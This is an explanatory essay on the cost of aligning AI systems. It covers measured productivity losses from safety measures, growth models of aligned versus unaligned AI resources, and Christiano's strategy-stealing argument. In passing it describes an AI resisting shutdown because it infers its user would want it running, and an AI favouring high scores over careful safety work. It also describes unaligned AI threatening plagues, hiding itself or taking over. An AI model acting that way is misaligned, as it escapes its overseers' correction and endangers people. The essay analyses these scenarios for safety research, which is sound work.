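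Sparse networks took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense networks of similar capability. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement but think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the best models. Studying each of three circuits in these networks by hand also took about a day of a researcher's time.

This figure covers only one part of alignment, because a readable network can still have bad goals that somebody has to find and correct. But developers may not need to run their products on sparse networks. Gao and colleagues propose linking a sparse network to a dense one and using the sparse network to study a narrow behaviour such as deception. The developer would then pay for the extra computation during research, while customers used the cheaper dense model.

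A dense model may be harder to explain than a sparse one, even with the same tools. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a large share of individual connections in sparse networks have explanations people can understand, while those in dense networks do not.

### A person in every decision

Involving a person in every decision can cost nearly as much as using a sparse network. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 launched in November 2026 at $40 per million output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments by which developers charge for text, and a million of them make roughly 750,000 English words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much. At $40 an hour, the reading would cost $2,000, fifty times the price of the text.

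The real ratio varies widely. Much of what a model writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, and a reviewer can check a sample. But people who can judge difficult code or legal argument earn more than $40 an hour and read it slowly.

People can also make the results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams tended to lose performance on decisions and did better on creating content.

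The result also depended on who was more skilled. When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance, perhaps because people overruled its correct answers. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so adding a person probably lowers performance more often now.

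These experiments measured the quality of the work and mostly did not test whether a person could catch an AI pursuing its own goals. An owner who distrusts the AI might reasonably keep a reviewer even if the reviewer slightly lowers average quality.

### How far the measurements can be extended

The following table gives the main results as τ, the share of productivity lost. For the benchmarks, τ is the share of correct answers or completed tasks lost to the safety measure. For the other results, τ is calculated from the extra expense of doing the same work.

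| Safety measure | Baseline | What it costs | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 classifiers (Anthropic) | Same model, no classifiers | Computing power | 1% |
| Fable 5.1's safeguards (paddo) | Mythos 5.1 | Tasks on one benchmark | 8% |
| SafeChain training (Huang and colleagues) | Same model before it | Reasoning | 11% |
| 2025 classifiers (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | Same model, no classifiers | Computing power | 19% |
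| DirectRefusal training (Huang and colleagues) | Same model before it | Reasoning | 49% |
| A person reading all output | Same model, unread | Wages | 98% |
| Sparse networks (Gao and colleagues) | Dense network of similar capability | Computing power | 99–99.9% |

Most of the measures with low figures are ones that companies use in their products, partly because a company would not adopt a method it found too expensive. Costs in commercial systems are therefore weak evidence of what full alignment would require. Academic experiments may overstate the cost, since a team that trains a model on 1,000 examples for a quarter of an hour will probably damage it more than a company with a year and a large budget would. The writer Scott Alexander's estimate of 1–2% is for a different quantity, the cost of safety rules to a whole country.

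The difference between Fable and Mythos is the cleanest comparison in the table, but it mostly measures the cost of preventing misuse. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5, because they are the same model. To measure the alignment tax in the same way, a developer would need a version of the model without its alignment training. That version is hard to define because some of the training also makes the model useful.

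All the systems in these comparisons are also imperfectly aligned, so the figures show only the loss in performance from partial alignment. The results for s1.1-32B suggest that further alignment could cause a larger loss. SafeChain reduced harmful answers by about 30 percentage points and lowered reasoning performance by 7 points. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers by 30 points more than SafeChain did, but lowered reasoning performance by 24 points more. These are different methods, and a better one might reach the same safety with a smaller loss, but a developer who extrapolated from the first 30 points would have badly underestimated the loss that came with the next 30.

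Stronger systems may also need safety measures that no developer has yet needed, since their overseers will struggle to judge their work. The cost of those measures is hard to estimate from refusal training. Even for misuse, the required safeguards have grown with capability. Anthropic used to block only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but decided with Fable 5 that this might no longer be enough. According to its documentation, it also gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because that model was better at hacking.

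Developers have repeatedly made safety measures less burdensome with practice. Anthropic cut the extra computing its classifiers required from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year. In August 2026, two months after launching Fable 5, it reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The fall in OpenAI's alignment time after GPT-3 fits the same pattern.

Fable 5.1 is a useful test of this reply because practice lowered the cost while growing capability raised it. Practice had the larger effect, at least over the three months from June to September. Despite the wider margin, Fable 5.1's safeguards caught fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models supplied about 4% of the text in its September tests, though this is not directly comparable with the June figure of 8% of tasks.

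That progress came mainly from telling harmless requests apart from dangerous ones, which can only help so much when both need the same knowledge. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. A more accurate classifier would not help those researchers much. Anthropic instead checks who they are and gives them access to a less restricted model, which recovers some of the lost performance but adds the cost of vetting each customer.

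## How a gap in efficiency grows over time

Alignment can leave a system behind its rivals by a fixed percentage, or it can make the system fall further behind every year. Suppose two groups of owners have 100 robots each, and the robots build more robots. One group gives up 10 robots at the start for alignment, and both stocks then grow by 30% a year. After ten years the groups have 1,379 and 1,241 robots, so the aligned group still has 90% as many as the other. If alignment instead makes every robot 10% less productive, the aligned stock grows by only 27% a year. It is 79% of the size of the other after ten years and about half the size after thirty.

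Training costs and delays resemble the one-off payment. At 30% annual growth, a three-month delay leaves a group about 6% behind, and the gap stays at 6% as long as both groups grow equally fast. Human review and computing power for classifiers are needed for every task, so they resemble the less productive robots.

A small difference in growth has large effects over a long enough period. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A growth difference of 0.7 percentage points a year is enough to produce that change.

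### The growth model

In a simple model of how fast a recurring cost shifts resources, unaligned systems reinvest everything they produce, and their resources grow continuously at a rate *g*. Aligned systems also reinvest everything but lose a share τ of their productivity, so their resources grow at (1 − τ)*g*. The two rates differ by τ*g*, so after *t* years the ratio of unaligned to aligned resources has grown by a factor of *e*^(τ*gt*), where *e* is about 2.718.

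If unaligned systems start with 1% of all resources, aligned systems start with 99 times as much. The two groups reach parity when *e*^(τ*gt*) equals 99, which takes ln(99)/(τ*g*) years, or about 4.6/(τ*g*). The table gives the years to parity for several growth rates and taxes.

| Growth rate *g* | τ = 1% | τ = 10% | τ = 50% | τ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11,488 | 1,149 | 230 | 128 |
| 8% | 5,744 | 574 | 115 | 64 |
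| 30% | 1,532 | 153 | 31 | 17 |
| 69% (doubling every year) | 663 | 66 | 13 | 7 |

Doubling the growth rate halves the time to parity, whatever the tax. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the world economy. The model's 30% is slightly faster because it compounds continuously. At exactly 30% a year, the time to parity would be 175 years instead of 153. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that machines and other physical capital could double in about a year once AI can do all human work.

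The lower rows of the table rest on contested forecasts. Davidson notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, and Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up this growth much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls Davidson's report a useful thought experiment with a limited method.

Cutting the starting share of unaligned systems from 1% of resources to 0.01% would only double the time they take to reach parity. A policy that kept out 99% of unaligned systems at the start would therefore delay parity but not prevent it.

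Aligned owners also grow richer while their share falls. With a 50% tax, their resources have grown 99-fold by the time unaligned systems have as much.

### A tenfold advantage

In his Arbital essay, Christiano estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage in the current world would multiply relative influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade. The lower figure comes from comparing the advantage with average economic growth, and the higher one from comparing it with the return on other investments. He concluded that even a very small amount of unaligned investment could soon greatly influence the world unless society responded strongly.

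He did not show his calculation, but the growth model gives similar figures. If ordinary resources grow at 4% a year, resources with a tenfold advantage grow at 40%. Compounded over ten years, that difference of 36 percentage points produces a relative gain of *e*^3.6, or about 37-fold. With a baseline of 8%, the difference is 72 points and the gain is about 1,300-fold. Starting from 1% of resources, unaligned systems would reach parity in about 13 years with the 4% baseline and 6 years with the 8% baseline.

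The higher figure depends on continuous compounding. If investors reinvested only once a year, the gains would still be about 20-fold and 165-fold. A 10% tax has a much smaller effect. If aligned resources grew at 4% or 8%, unaligned resources would gain only about 5% or 9% on them per decade.

### Whether a productivity gap slows growth

The model assumes that a system with half the productivity grows half as fast, which has not been true of most economies. Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two. As long as production needs workers, each extra machine adds less than the last, and investment alone cannot sustain growth. In standard models of such an economy, a country that is 10% less productive ends up poorer by a fixed proportion but grows as fast as other countries in the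 long run.

Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, extra machines stay useful and better technology raises the growth rate itself. The same alignment tax could therefore leave a fixed gap in an economy that still needs workers and a widening gap in one that does not.

Data on companies also suggest that productivity gaps do not compound today. Many economic theories predict that firms with above-average productivity gain market share each year and the rest lose it. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) tested this prediction on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In the median industry, productivity explained only 14–19% of the variation in sales growth, depending on the country.

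Almost all of that came from changes in a firm's productivity, and almost none from how productive it already was. In a typical industry, a firm that became 10% more productive grew about two percentage points faster that year. The next year its growth returned to normal, even if it kept the whole improvement. A lasting productivity advantage therefore brought a single gain in size, the same pattern as a one-off cost.

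Large gaps can also persist for years. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, reports that within narrow American industries, a plant near the top typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom, equivalent to a τ of nearly 50%. He and two co-authors also measured a safety cost much like an alignment tax. Clean-air rules reduced productivity by an average of 4.8% at heavily polluting plants that survived, a figure that excludes any plants the rules drove out of business.

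These firms had to find customers and hire and manage people, which slows a productive firm's expansion. AI systems that could copy themselves and build their own factories would face fewer of these obstacles, so the link between productivity and growth would probably be stronger for them.

The effect of an efficiency gap also depends on how easily buyers can switch producers. Syverson found smaller productivity gaps among ready-mixed concrete plants where many operated close together, because customers could easily switch and the least efficient plants had to improve or close. Kokotajlo similarly argues that if unaligned AI systems gain only a little by disregarding ethical limits, the gain is a worry only when competition over cost and performance is extremely intense, and that it needs time to outweigh differences in luck.

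The variation in firms' growth suggests how long an efficiency gap would take to outweigh luck. In the data of Dosi and colleagues, the standard deviation of growth rates within a French industry was about 20 percentage points. Suppose all of that variation was luck, independent from year to year. If firms otherwise grow 30% a year, a 10% tax slows an aligned firm's growth by three percentage points a year, which would take about 44 years to outweigh a typical run of luck. A 90% tax slows growth by 27 points a year and would outweigh luck within the first year. Luck largely averages out across thousands of firms, so a small tax would show up much sooner in the total share of aligned systems than in any one firm's growth.

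### Spending and saving

People want to live on some of what their AI systems produce. If aligned owners consume 20% of their output while unaligned systems reinvest everything, the effect on growth is the same as a 20% alignment tax, even if alignment itself does not reduce output. Adding an actual alignment tax of 10% brings the total to 28%. The share people consume could shrink as they get richer, since a fixed standard of living would take less of their income.

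Saving more can also offset the tax. If unaligned systems reinvest 80% of their output, aligned owners with a 10% tax can keep pace by reinvesting 89%. With a 50% tax, they would have to reinvest 160% of their output, so saving alone would not be enough.

In economic theory, patience matters a great deal in the long run. For a simple economy in which households cannot borrow, Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved the economist Frank Ramsey's conjecture that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, found that less patient people can keep some capital if people without wealth keep joining the economy. Trammell and Patel expect the highest savers to end up with nearly everything once capital replaces labour.

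Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to gather resources first and spend them later, whether they want happy people or copies of themselves. An aligned system could therefore save as much as an unaligned one if its users let it. But he also thought that most people's preferences concern what happens to them in the near term, and a system that respects those preferences will spend more and grow more slowly.

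### Land, energy and chips

Growth cannot continue forever, and a limit on it protects aligned systems with a small tax much better than those with a large one. The factor *e*^(τ*gt*) is the total growth of unaligned resources, *e*^(*gt*), raised to the power τ. For a given tax, the shift in shares therefore depends only on how much unaligned resources grow in total, not on how long that takes. To reach parity from a 1% share, unaligned resources must grow 165-fold if the tax is 90%, 9,801-fold if it is 50%, and about 10^20-fold if it is 10%.

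Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so capturing all of it could raise output about a billionfold. If unaligned resources grew a billionfold and then stopped growing, their share would rise from 1% to only about 7% with a 10% tax, but to more than 99% with a 50% tax. More efficient use of energy would raise the limit, but it would have to add another factor of about 10^11 for unaligned resources to reach half the total with a 10% tax.

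A chip shortage can also hurt aligned systems. If supply is fixed for a year and an aligned system gets 10% less out of each chip, users of unaligned systems can afford to pay 11% more per chip and may outbid users of aligned ones. Shares could then shift faster than in the growth model.

Owners of scarce resources are better protected than buyers. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive no more than 5% of world income, but expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Landowners could then rent their land to whoever could use it most productively, however inefficient their own AI was.

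### Property rights

Rental income depends on property rights. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that present property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. If the law lets AI systems own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. They might also agree to take human property while respecting one another's. In that case, unaligned systems could act as soon as they were strong enough to win, without waiting for parity, and the times in the table would be too long.

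If property rights did hold, a falling share might be tolerable. Mowshowitz would happily accept a world in which he was a thousand times richer and did not age while others owned galaxies. He worries more that great wealth brings power, which its holders could use to change the rules. So the 99-fold gain for aligned owners in the model is secure only if the side overtaking them cannot take it.

Governments could also override property rights to help aligned owners. If a government took a share τ of the returns on unaligned systems, both sides would grow equally fast. But investors can move their money, and Trammell and Patel show that fast growth makes this easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at 100%.

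### Copying and accelerating growth

Aligned owners could limit their losses by copying the methods that make unaligned systems more productive. If they adopt every improvement two years late and growth is 30% a year, their competitors stay about 1.8 times as rich as they are, instead of pulling further ahead each year. Forethought gives the examples of Japan and China, which grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer copied and improved on American training techniques.

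Copying matters more if growth keeps accelerating, because even a one-off disadvantage can then grow. Forethought considers an economy in which output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output, so the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If two such economies start with 100 and 90 units and do not trade, the smaller has 474 units when the larger reaches 1,000, and only 826 when the larger reaches 10,000.

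Accelerating growth would not necessarily favour unaligned systems, because larger economies grow faster in this model. A group with 1% of the world's resources would grow more slowly than the other 99% unless the majority traded with it. If everyone trades, the separate economies grow more like a single one, and traders also learn from one another's products.

Two changes could make copying harder. Poor countries caught up partly by giving underused workers imported machines to work with, and Trammell and Patel expect that opportunity to disappear when machines no longer need workers. A commenter on Forethought's essay added that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems rather than people held the important secrets.

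Copying also works only for methods that are compatible with alignment. An aligned owner can adopt a better robot design or a cheaper way to train a model. But if a rival saves money by leaving out the checks that keep its systems under control, an owner who does the same no longer has an aligned system.

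## Whether unaligned AI has advantages that alignment cannot copy

Even if alignment cost nothing, an unaligned AI might gain influence in ways that aligned systems could not. For example, it could threaten to release a plague, whereas an aligned system has to keep its users alive. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers the more hopeful possibility that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equally good one. If so, people who start with most of the world's resources should keep most of them.

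The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it. Christiano explained that an aligned AI doesn't need to watch and imitate its rival, because it can find good strategies the same way the rival did.

### The coalition theorem

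Christiano's argument starts from a result Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total, which could represent all the resources in the reachable universe. The games are symmetric, meaning a player's share depends on what everyone does, not on who the player is.

Suppose unaligned AIs make up 1% of the players, and humans with aligned AIs make up the other 99%. The humans split into 99 groups, each the size of the unaligned coalition, and every group independently adopts that coalition's strategy. There are now 100 interchangeable groups, so each can expect 1% of the total, and the humans together can expect 99%. The humans don't need to know why the strategy works, because the result holds whatever the facts about the world turn out to be.

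A minority has no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player names a number, and everyone who named the most popular one shares the total. The members of a majority can secretly agree on a random number from 1 to 1,000 and all name it. Each outsider then has a one in a thousand chance of getting anything.

Majorities can also do worse than their size would suggest, as a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out. Suppose five players start with 20 points each and choose red or blue. Each player on the more popular colour then gives 10 points to each player on the less popular one. Two players who agree to choose different colours will together finish with at least 50 of the 100 points, whatever the other three do. The three can't fully copy this strategy, because after two of them pair up, one is left over. Against a rival with only 1% of the players, leftover players make almost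 no difference to the majority's result.

The theorem has a more serious limitation, which Taylor acknowledged. The majority has to know its rival's strategy and be able to copy it, but the best way to gain resources depends on a group's starting position. A plan to charge ships for using a harbour doesn't help a group that doesn't own one. The majority would instead have to copy the rival's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor did not know how to define that.

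### From the theorem to the world

Christiano's assumption is meant to bridge this gap. With it, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who use aligned AI start with 99% of the world's resources.
2. Their AI is as capable as unaligned AI with the same resources.
3. For any strategy that gains an unaligned AI influence, these people have one that gains them as much, in a form they can later use for whatever they decide they want.
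4. Nobody can gain by destroying, or threatening to destroy, what others have.
5. These people can therefore expect to end up with at least 99% of the influence over the future.

Cheap alignment secures only the second premise. Christiano treats the fourth as part of the third, but the two can fail for different reasons.

He thinks most ordinary ways of gathering resources satisfy the third premise. If an unaligned AI makes money by running a shipping company, an aligned AI can run one too and put the profit in its user's bank account. A majority can also copy a minority's tactic of working mainly with partners who share its values, since the majority has more such partners. Politics is harder, because a parliament's obscure rules might help one set of values in a way that supporters of another can't copy.

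The influence has to be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano thinks they can wait to decide. Present decisions might speed up or delay space settlement by decades, but how much of the universe people can reach depends on events that take place over billions of years.

Shah doubted that the first premise would hold. He agreed that if humans had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and weren't fighting one another, they would probably keep at least that share. But he was more worried that developers would fail to solve alignment and deploy their systems anyway, and he expected unaligned AI to get most of the resources if that happened.

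Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. In a poll attached to the post, 23 forum members estimated the probability that he was right. The median was 28%, and only four gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo gave 21%. The voters were a small, self-selected group, but they knew the argument well.

### Goals that are easy to measure

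Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build highly capable AI without learning to align it. The assumption could also fail partially. If developers can align AI only with goals that are easy to measure, people with those goals will have an advantage over everyone else in gaining influence.

AI models may already show a mild form of this problem. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that largely wants to help but also wants to score well, which makes its safety research too sloppy to reduce the risk from later systems. The essay calls this somewhat similar to the current situation. Such an AI could do excellent work for a trading firm, which can check its profits every evening, but poor work for a safety team, which may not discover a mistake for years.

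Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a way to make this precise in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*. He measures a system's optimisation power towards a goal by how unlikely it would be to find an equally good policy by chance. A system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 policies has 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. A system is compatible with strategy-stealing, roughly, if it has the same power whichever goal its user gives it. Even a system that never disobeyed anyone would fail this test if it had 10 bits for raising profits and 3 for improving public health.

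### Users who do not know what to ask for

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano wants AI systems that leave their users in control and let them correct mistakes. Dai argued that such a system would inherit its user's poor judgement, while an unaligned rival would plan for itself with superhuman skill. The user might not realise that a location, a reputation or a technology with a long lead time was worth acquiring until the rival already had it.

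Christiano replied that the user would ask the AI to make money and then keep the user in control of the resulting company and its profits, rather than give it a narrow instruction such as "start a car company". Even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for resources that are useful for many long-term goals. If the user could see that rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI would serve the user better by doing the same.

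Dai answered with a chess example. Someone playing against a superhuman program may know that it is getting into better positions but have no idea how to respond. The player's only hope is to let another program choose every move solely to win, which means the player no longer directs the game in any useful sense.

Christiano's answer depends on what users would want after careful thought, which may differ from what they say now. This removes much of the handicap, because the AI can act on plans its user has not thought of, but it also makes the user's control less secure. Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist being shut down. Christiano accepted that people might want to guarantee their ability to correct an AI even when they would not, on reflection, prefer it. That guarantee could make the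 system less competitive and so contribute to the alignment tax.

The tension is greatest when decisions are fast and hard to explain. *AI as Strategist* (2026), a RAND researcher's analysis of experiments with AI in strategy-making, describes agents that trade dozens of moves a day while probing for an advantage. It warns that human decision-makers may become helpless observers. A leader who insisted on understanding every move would fall behind, but would have little control if they approved them all unread. In slower competition, such as building factories or buying land, people would have time to question the AI's plan and ask other systems to check it.

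Christiano added in the comments that some people may also give resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Better alignment methods would not help people who chose not to use them.

### Human fragility

An aligned AI has to keep its users alive, because they want to live and need time to decide what they want. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, the standard example of an arbitrary goal, doesn't have to keep anyone alive. It could threaten to release an engineered plague unless people gave it more resources. Its aligned rivals couldn't use the same threat against it, because a plague would not hurt it.

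Machines are vulnerable in other ways, because they depend on power stations, chip factories and other complex infrastructure. Christiano notes that this could be a greater or smaller liability than people's dependence on ecosystems. But aligned AI systems depend on the same infrastructure, so people and aligned AI together have both weaknesses.

If an AI aims to do whatever its user wants, changing the user's mind also changes what the AI does, so a rival might not need to hurt anyone. Users could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but few people would want to live like that.

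Critics of the assumption point out that an AI indifferent to human survival could start a war or a pandemic instead of just threatening one. If it controlled 1% of resources and killed the people who controlled the rest, it could end up with everything. It might also keep its existence secret, so that the majority wouldn't know they had an opponent. Some critics think the assumption is so clearly false that it isn't worth using.

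Christiano replies that a majority can stop a minority without copying it. If a terrorist group plans to make a biological weapon, for example, the authorities arrest its members and seize its laboratory rather than make a biological weapon themselves. But the majority has to find the laboratory in time. If a weapon from one hidden laboratory could kill almost everyone, a 99-to-1 advantage in resources might not be enough.

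### Threats and destruction

Threats can work even when both sides are equally fragile. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority has no equivalent threat, because it would give up 99% of the world to deprive the minority of 1%. Taylor's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the total is fixed.

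Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem was but could imagine it being a big deal. The threat works only if the majority believes it and is willing to give in. If the majority had a reputation for never giving in, the minority would have less reason to make the threat, but the majority would be taking a terrible risk if the minority was willing to carry it out.

Unaligned AIs might also be better at acting together. Two systems whose goals are easy to write down could agree on an exact compromise and pursue it as one. People who want to keep their options open need institutions to manage what they own jointly. Christiano thought existing forms of governance were good enough to prevent a large disadvantage, but Dai was unsure because governing large groups may be hard.

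### Patience and appetite for risk

People want things besides influence over the distant future. In Christiano's example, humans control 99% of resources but spend only a tenth of them on that future, while an unaligned AI spends all of its 1% on it. The AI then accounts for about 9% of spending on the distant future. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage and thinks the majority could recover the loss, perhaps by taxing savers. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could cost humanity much of the universe's potential value.

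Willingness to take risks creates a similar asymmetry. Suppose a source of energy doubled its owner's growth but carried a 1% chance each year of destroying all life. An AI that did not care whether the world survived would use it, and nobody else could match its growth without adding to the danger. Even if only the reckless AI used it, the chance that anyone was still alive after fifty years would be about 60%.

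Gambles that can ruin only the gambler are easier to copy. A thousand aligned owners could each make a risky investment and agree to share the proceeds, so that the winners' gains covered the losers' losses. This works as long as the investments don't all fail together.

Christiano did not think recklessness was a big problem overall, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than are careless, but he thought the difference was too small to outweigh this. He added that this depended on the technology and that he could easily be wrong.

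### Whether good values can compete

These examples all concern ways of gaining influence, but an aligned AI could also be at a disadvantage because of what its users want to do with their influence. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguished two sources of alignment tax, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal and the goal itself. If users want an AI that never lies, it may lose to one that lies whenever lying helps, even if making it honest took no extra resources.

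Nick Bostrom raised a version of this problem in 2004, in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He worried that competition could eliminate much of what people value, such as art, humour, play and friendship, if these activities took time from productive work. Some of them may have evolved because they showed off the strength or intelligence of whoever could spare the effort. Artificial minds might demonstrate their abilities with less effort, by letting others inspect them. In the worst case, efficient minds would hand over one function after another to standard modules until the economy was advanced but had no conscious beings in it.

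Bostrom proposed governing the competition through a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which could be a democratic world government. This authority might use taxes and laws to let those who pursue valued activities remain competitive. It would have to cover everyone, because any group outside its reach could keep growing at the faster rate.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that good values need not be nearly so great a disadvantage. He imagined two civilisations that start settling the universe from neighbouring places. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. In his view, the Eudaimonians could expand just as aggressively at first and start creating happy lives once they had reached the most distant galaxies available.

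The only disadvantage of this plan is that the probes must carry extra instructions for later. A self-copying probe already needs a vast store of technical and astronomical data, and the instructions might add one part in a billion to it. Data makes up only a small part of a probe's weight, so Shulman supposed that the probe might travel slower by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts over 10 billion light years, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

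Because space is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years, so the race ends before this tiny handicap matters. In an infinite universe, the handicap would eventually be decisive. Shulman also thought the instructions would survive the journey, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

He makes a strong case that having a purpose need not slow a settler down. The case is weaker on Earth, where people want to live well now and can't put off eating or raising children until a race is over. It also depends on settlers being very patient and able to defend a galaxy after they stop expanding.

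Carlsmith describes another way the Locusts might win. Suppose that burning a galaxy's resources made the next stage of travel 1% faster, a much larger difference than one part in a trillion. If the slower fleet started with a lead of 10 light years, the faster one would catch up after about 1,000 light years, very early in a race of billions of light years. The Eudaimonians could keep pace only by burning galaxies that they would rather have used for other things.

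The Eudaimonians might not have to burn all their resources. Shulman noted that burning resources for speed becomes pointless as the last reachable galaxies fill up. If galaxies are evenly spread and settlers burn everything in the first 90% of the distance, the outer 10% still contains about 27% of the total volume. The Eudaimonians would lose a great deal but keep much of what they claimed near the edge, provided they could defend it.

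Defence may matter more than speed. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defenders roughly an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, and estimated that unrestrained competition with Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people make such predictions. The commenter also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would spread through space and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, even good defences around each galaxy would not stop it.

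Carlsmith distinguishes wasteful competition from competition with Locusts because only wasteful competition has a solution that everyone would welcome. Two civilisations that want galaxies for different purposes can both gain by agreeing not to burn them. A true Locust has no reason to agree, since it wants rapid growth and consumption. Stopping it would require preventing anyone from creating such a being, or keeping it too weak to win.

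An audience member asked whether the assumption fails in favour of bad values in particular, and Carlsmith conceded that he had been free to choose the rival. Many bad value systems have disadvantages of their own, and perhaps nobody will ever build a pure Locust. But he also suspects that competition pushes agents towards valuing growth for its own sake, because agents that do so gain an advantage. If so, Locusts could develop gradually without anyone intending to create them.

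He is also unsure how bad a world of Locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and an intelligent being that reflects on itself may well be conscious. He still thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures would require restraining it a good deal. Such restraint frightens him too, because an authority strong enough to prevent Locusts could become a tyranny or stop all change.

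### Which failures better techniques could fix

Alignment research could help most with goals that are hard to measure. If researchers found a reliable way to train AI on work that people struggle to check, AI could be as useful to a safety team as to a trading firm. The method would probably never be perfect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training always produces a model that departs somewhat from its intended objective, because the model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, its training data are limited, and the training process may not find the best available version.

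These errors are a loss for a developer who wanted one goal and got another, but not for an unaligned AI, which pursues whatever goal it ended up with. Still, Maier and colleagues show only that errors are unavoidable, not that they must be large. If an AI makes small mistakes about what its user wants and the user can correct them, it may lose very little in competition.

Better techniques could partly resolve Dai's objection. A user does not have to understand every step of a plan if other trustworthy AI systems can check it and explain the important choices. This would make deferring to the user less of a disadvantage in business or research, where a delay of an hour rarely matters. It would help less in a fast conflict, because people need time to read even a good explanation.

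Other kinds of technology could make humans less fragile. Vaccines, air filters and secure shelters would make a plague less useful as a weapon, and aligned AI could help develop them. Research on persuasion might make people harder to manipulate. These defenses would remove advantages that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit, though they would not directly reduce the alignment tax.

No alignment technique, even one with zero alignment tax, would stop a minority from threatening to destroy the world, taking reckless risks with it or valuing growth above everything else. The majority would have to stop this minority, and might still be able to under a moderate tax. With 99% of resources and a 50% tax, the majority would have almost fifty times its opponents' productive capacity to use for finding and stopping them. That advantage would shrink the longer the majority waited, and would help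 little if its members could not agree to act.

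## What being first is worth

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead to pay for alignment. Suppose it would take the leader *T* months to finish a powerful AI system if it ignored alignment, and its nearest rival, also ignoring alignment, would take *L* months longer. With a tax of τ, the leader works at 1 − τ of its normal productivity, so the same job takes *T*/(1 − τ) months. The leader still finishes first, or at worst ties, if this is no longer than *T* + *L*, which means that

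τ ≤ *L* / (*T* + *L*)

With a year of work left, a three-month lead covers a tax of up to 20%, and a twelve-month lead covers up to 50%. The table gives the maximum for other leads.

| Lead | 3 months of work left | 12 months left | 36 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 months | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 6 months | 67% | 33% | 14% |
| 12 months | 80% | 50% | 25% |

The leader's maximum total delay is *L* in every case. Near the end of a project, the same delay allows a much heavier tax because the leader bears it for less time. A one-off delay, such as a month of extra testing, has to be shorter than the lead. If the rival also bears an alignment tax, the leader can bear a heavier one. With a year left and a three-month lead, a 10% tax on the rival raises the leader's limit from 20% to 28%.

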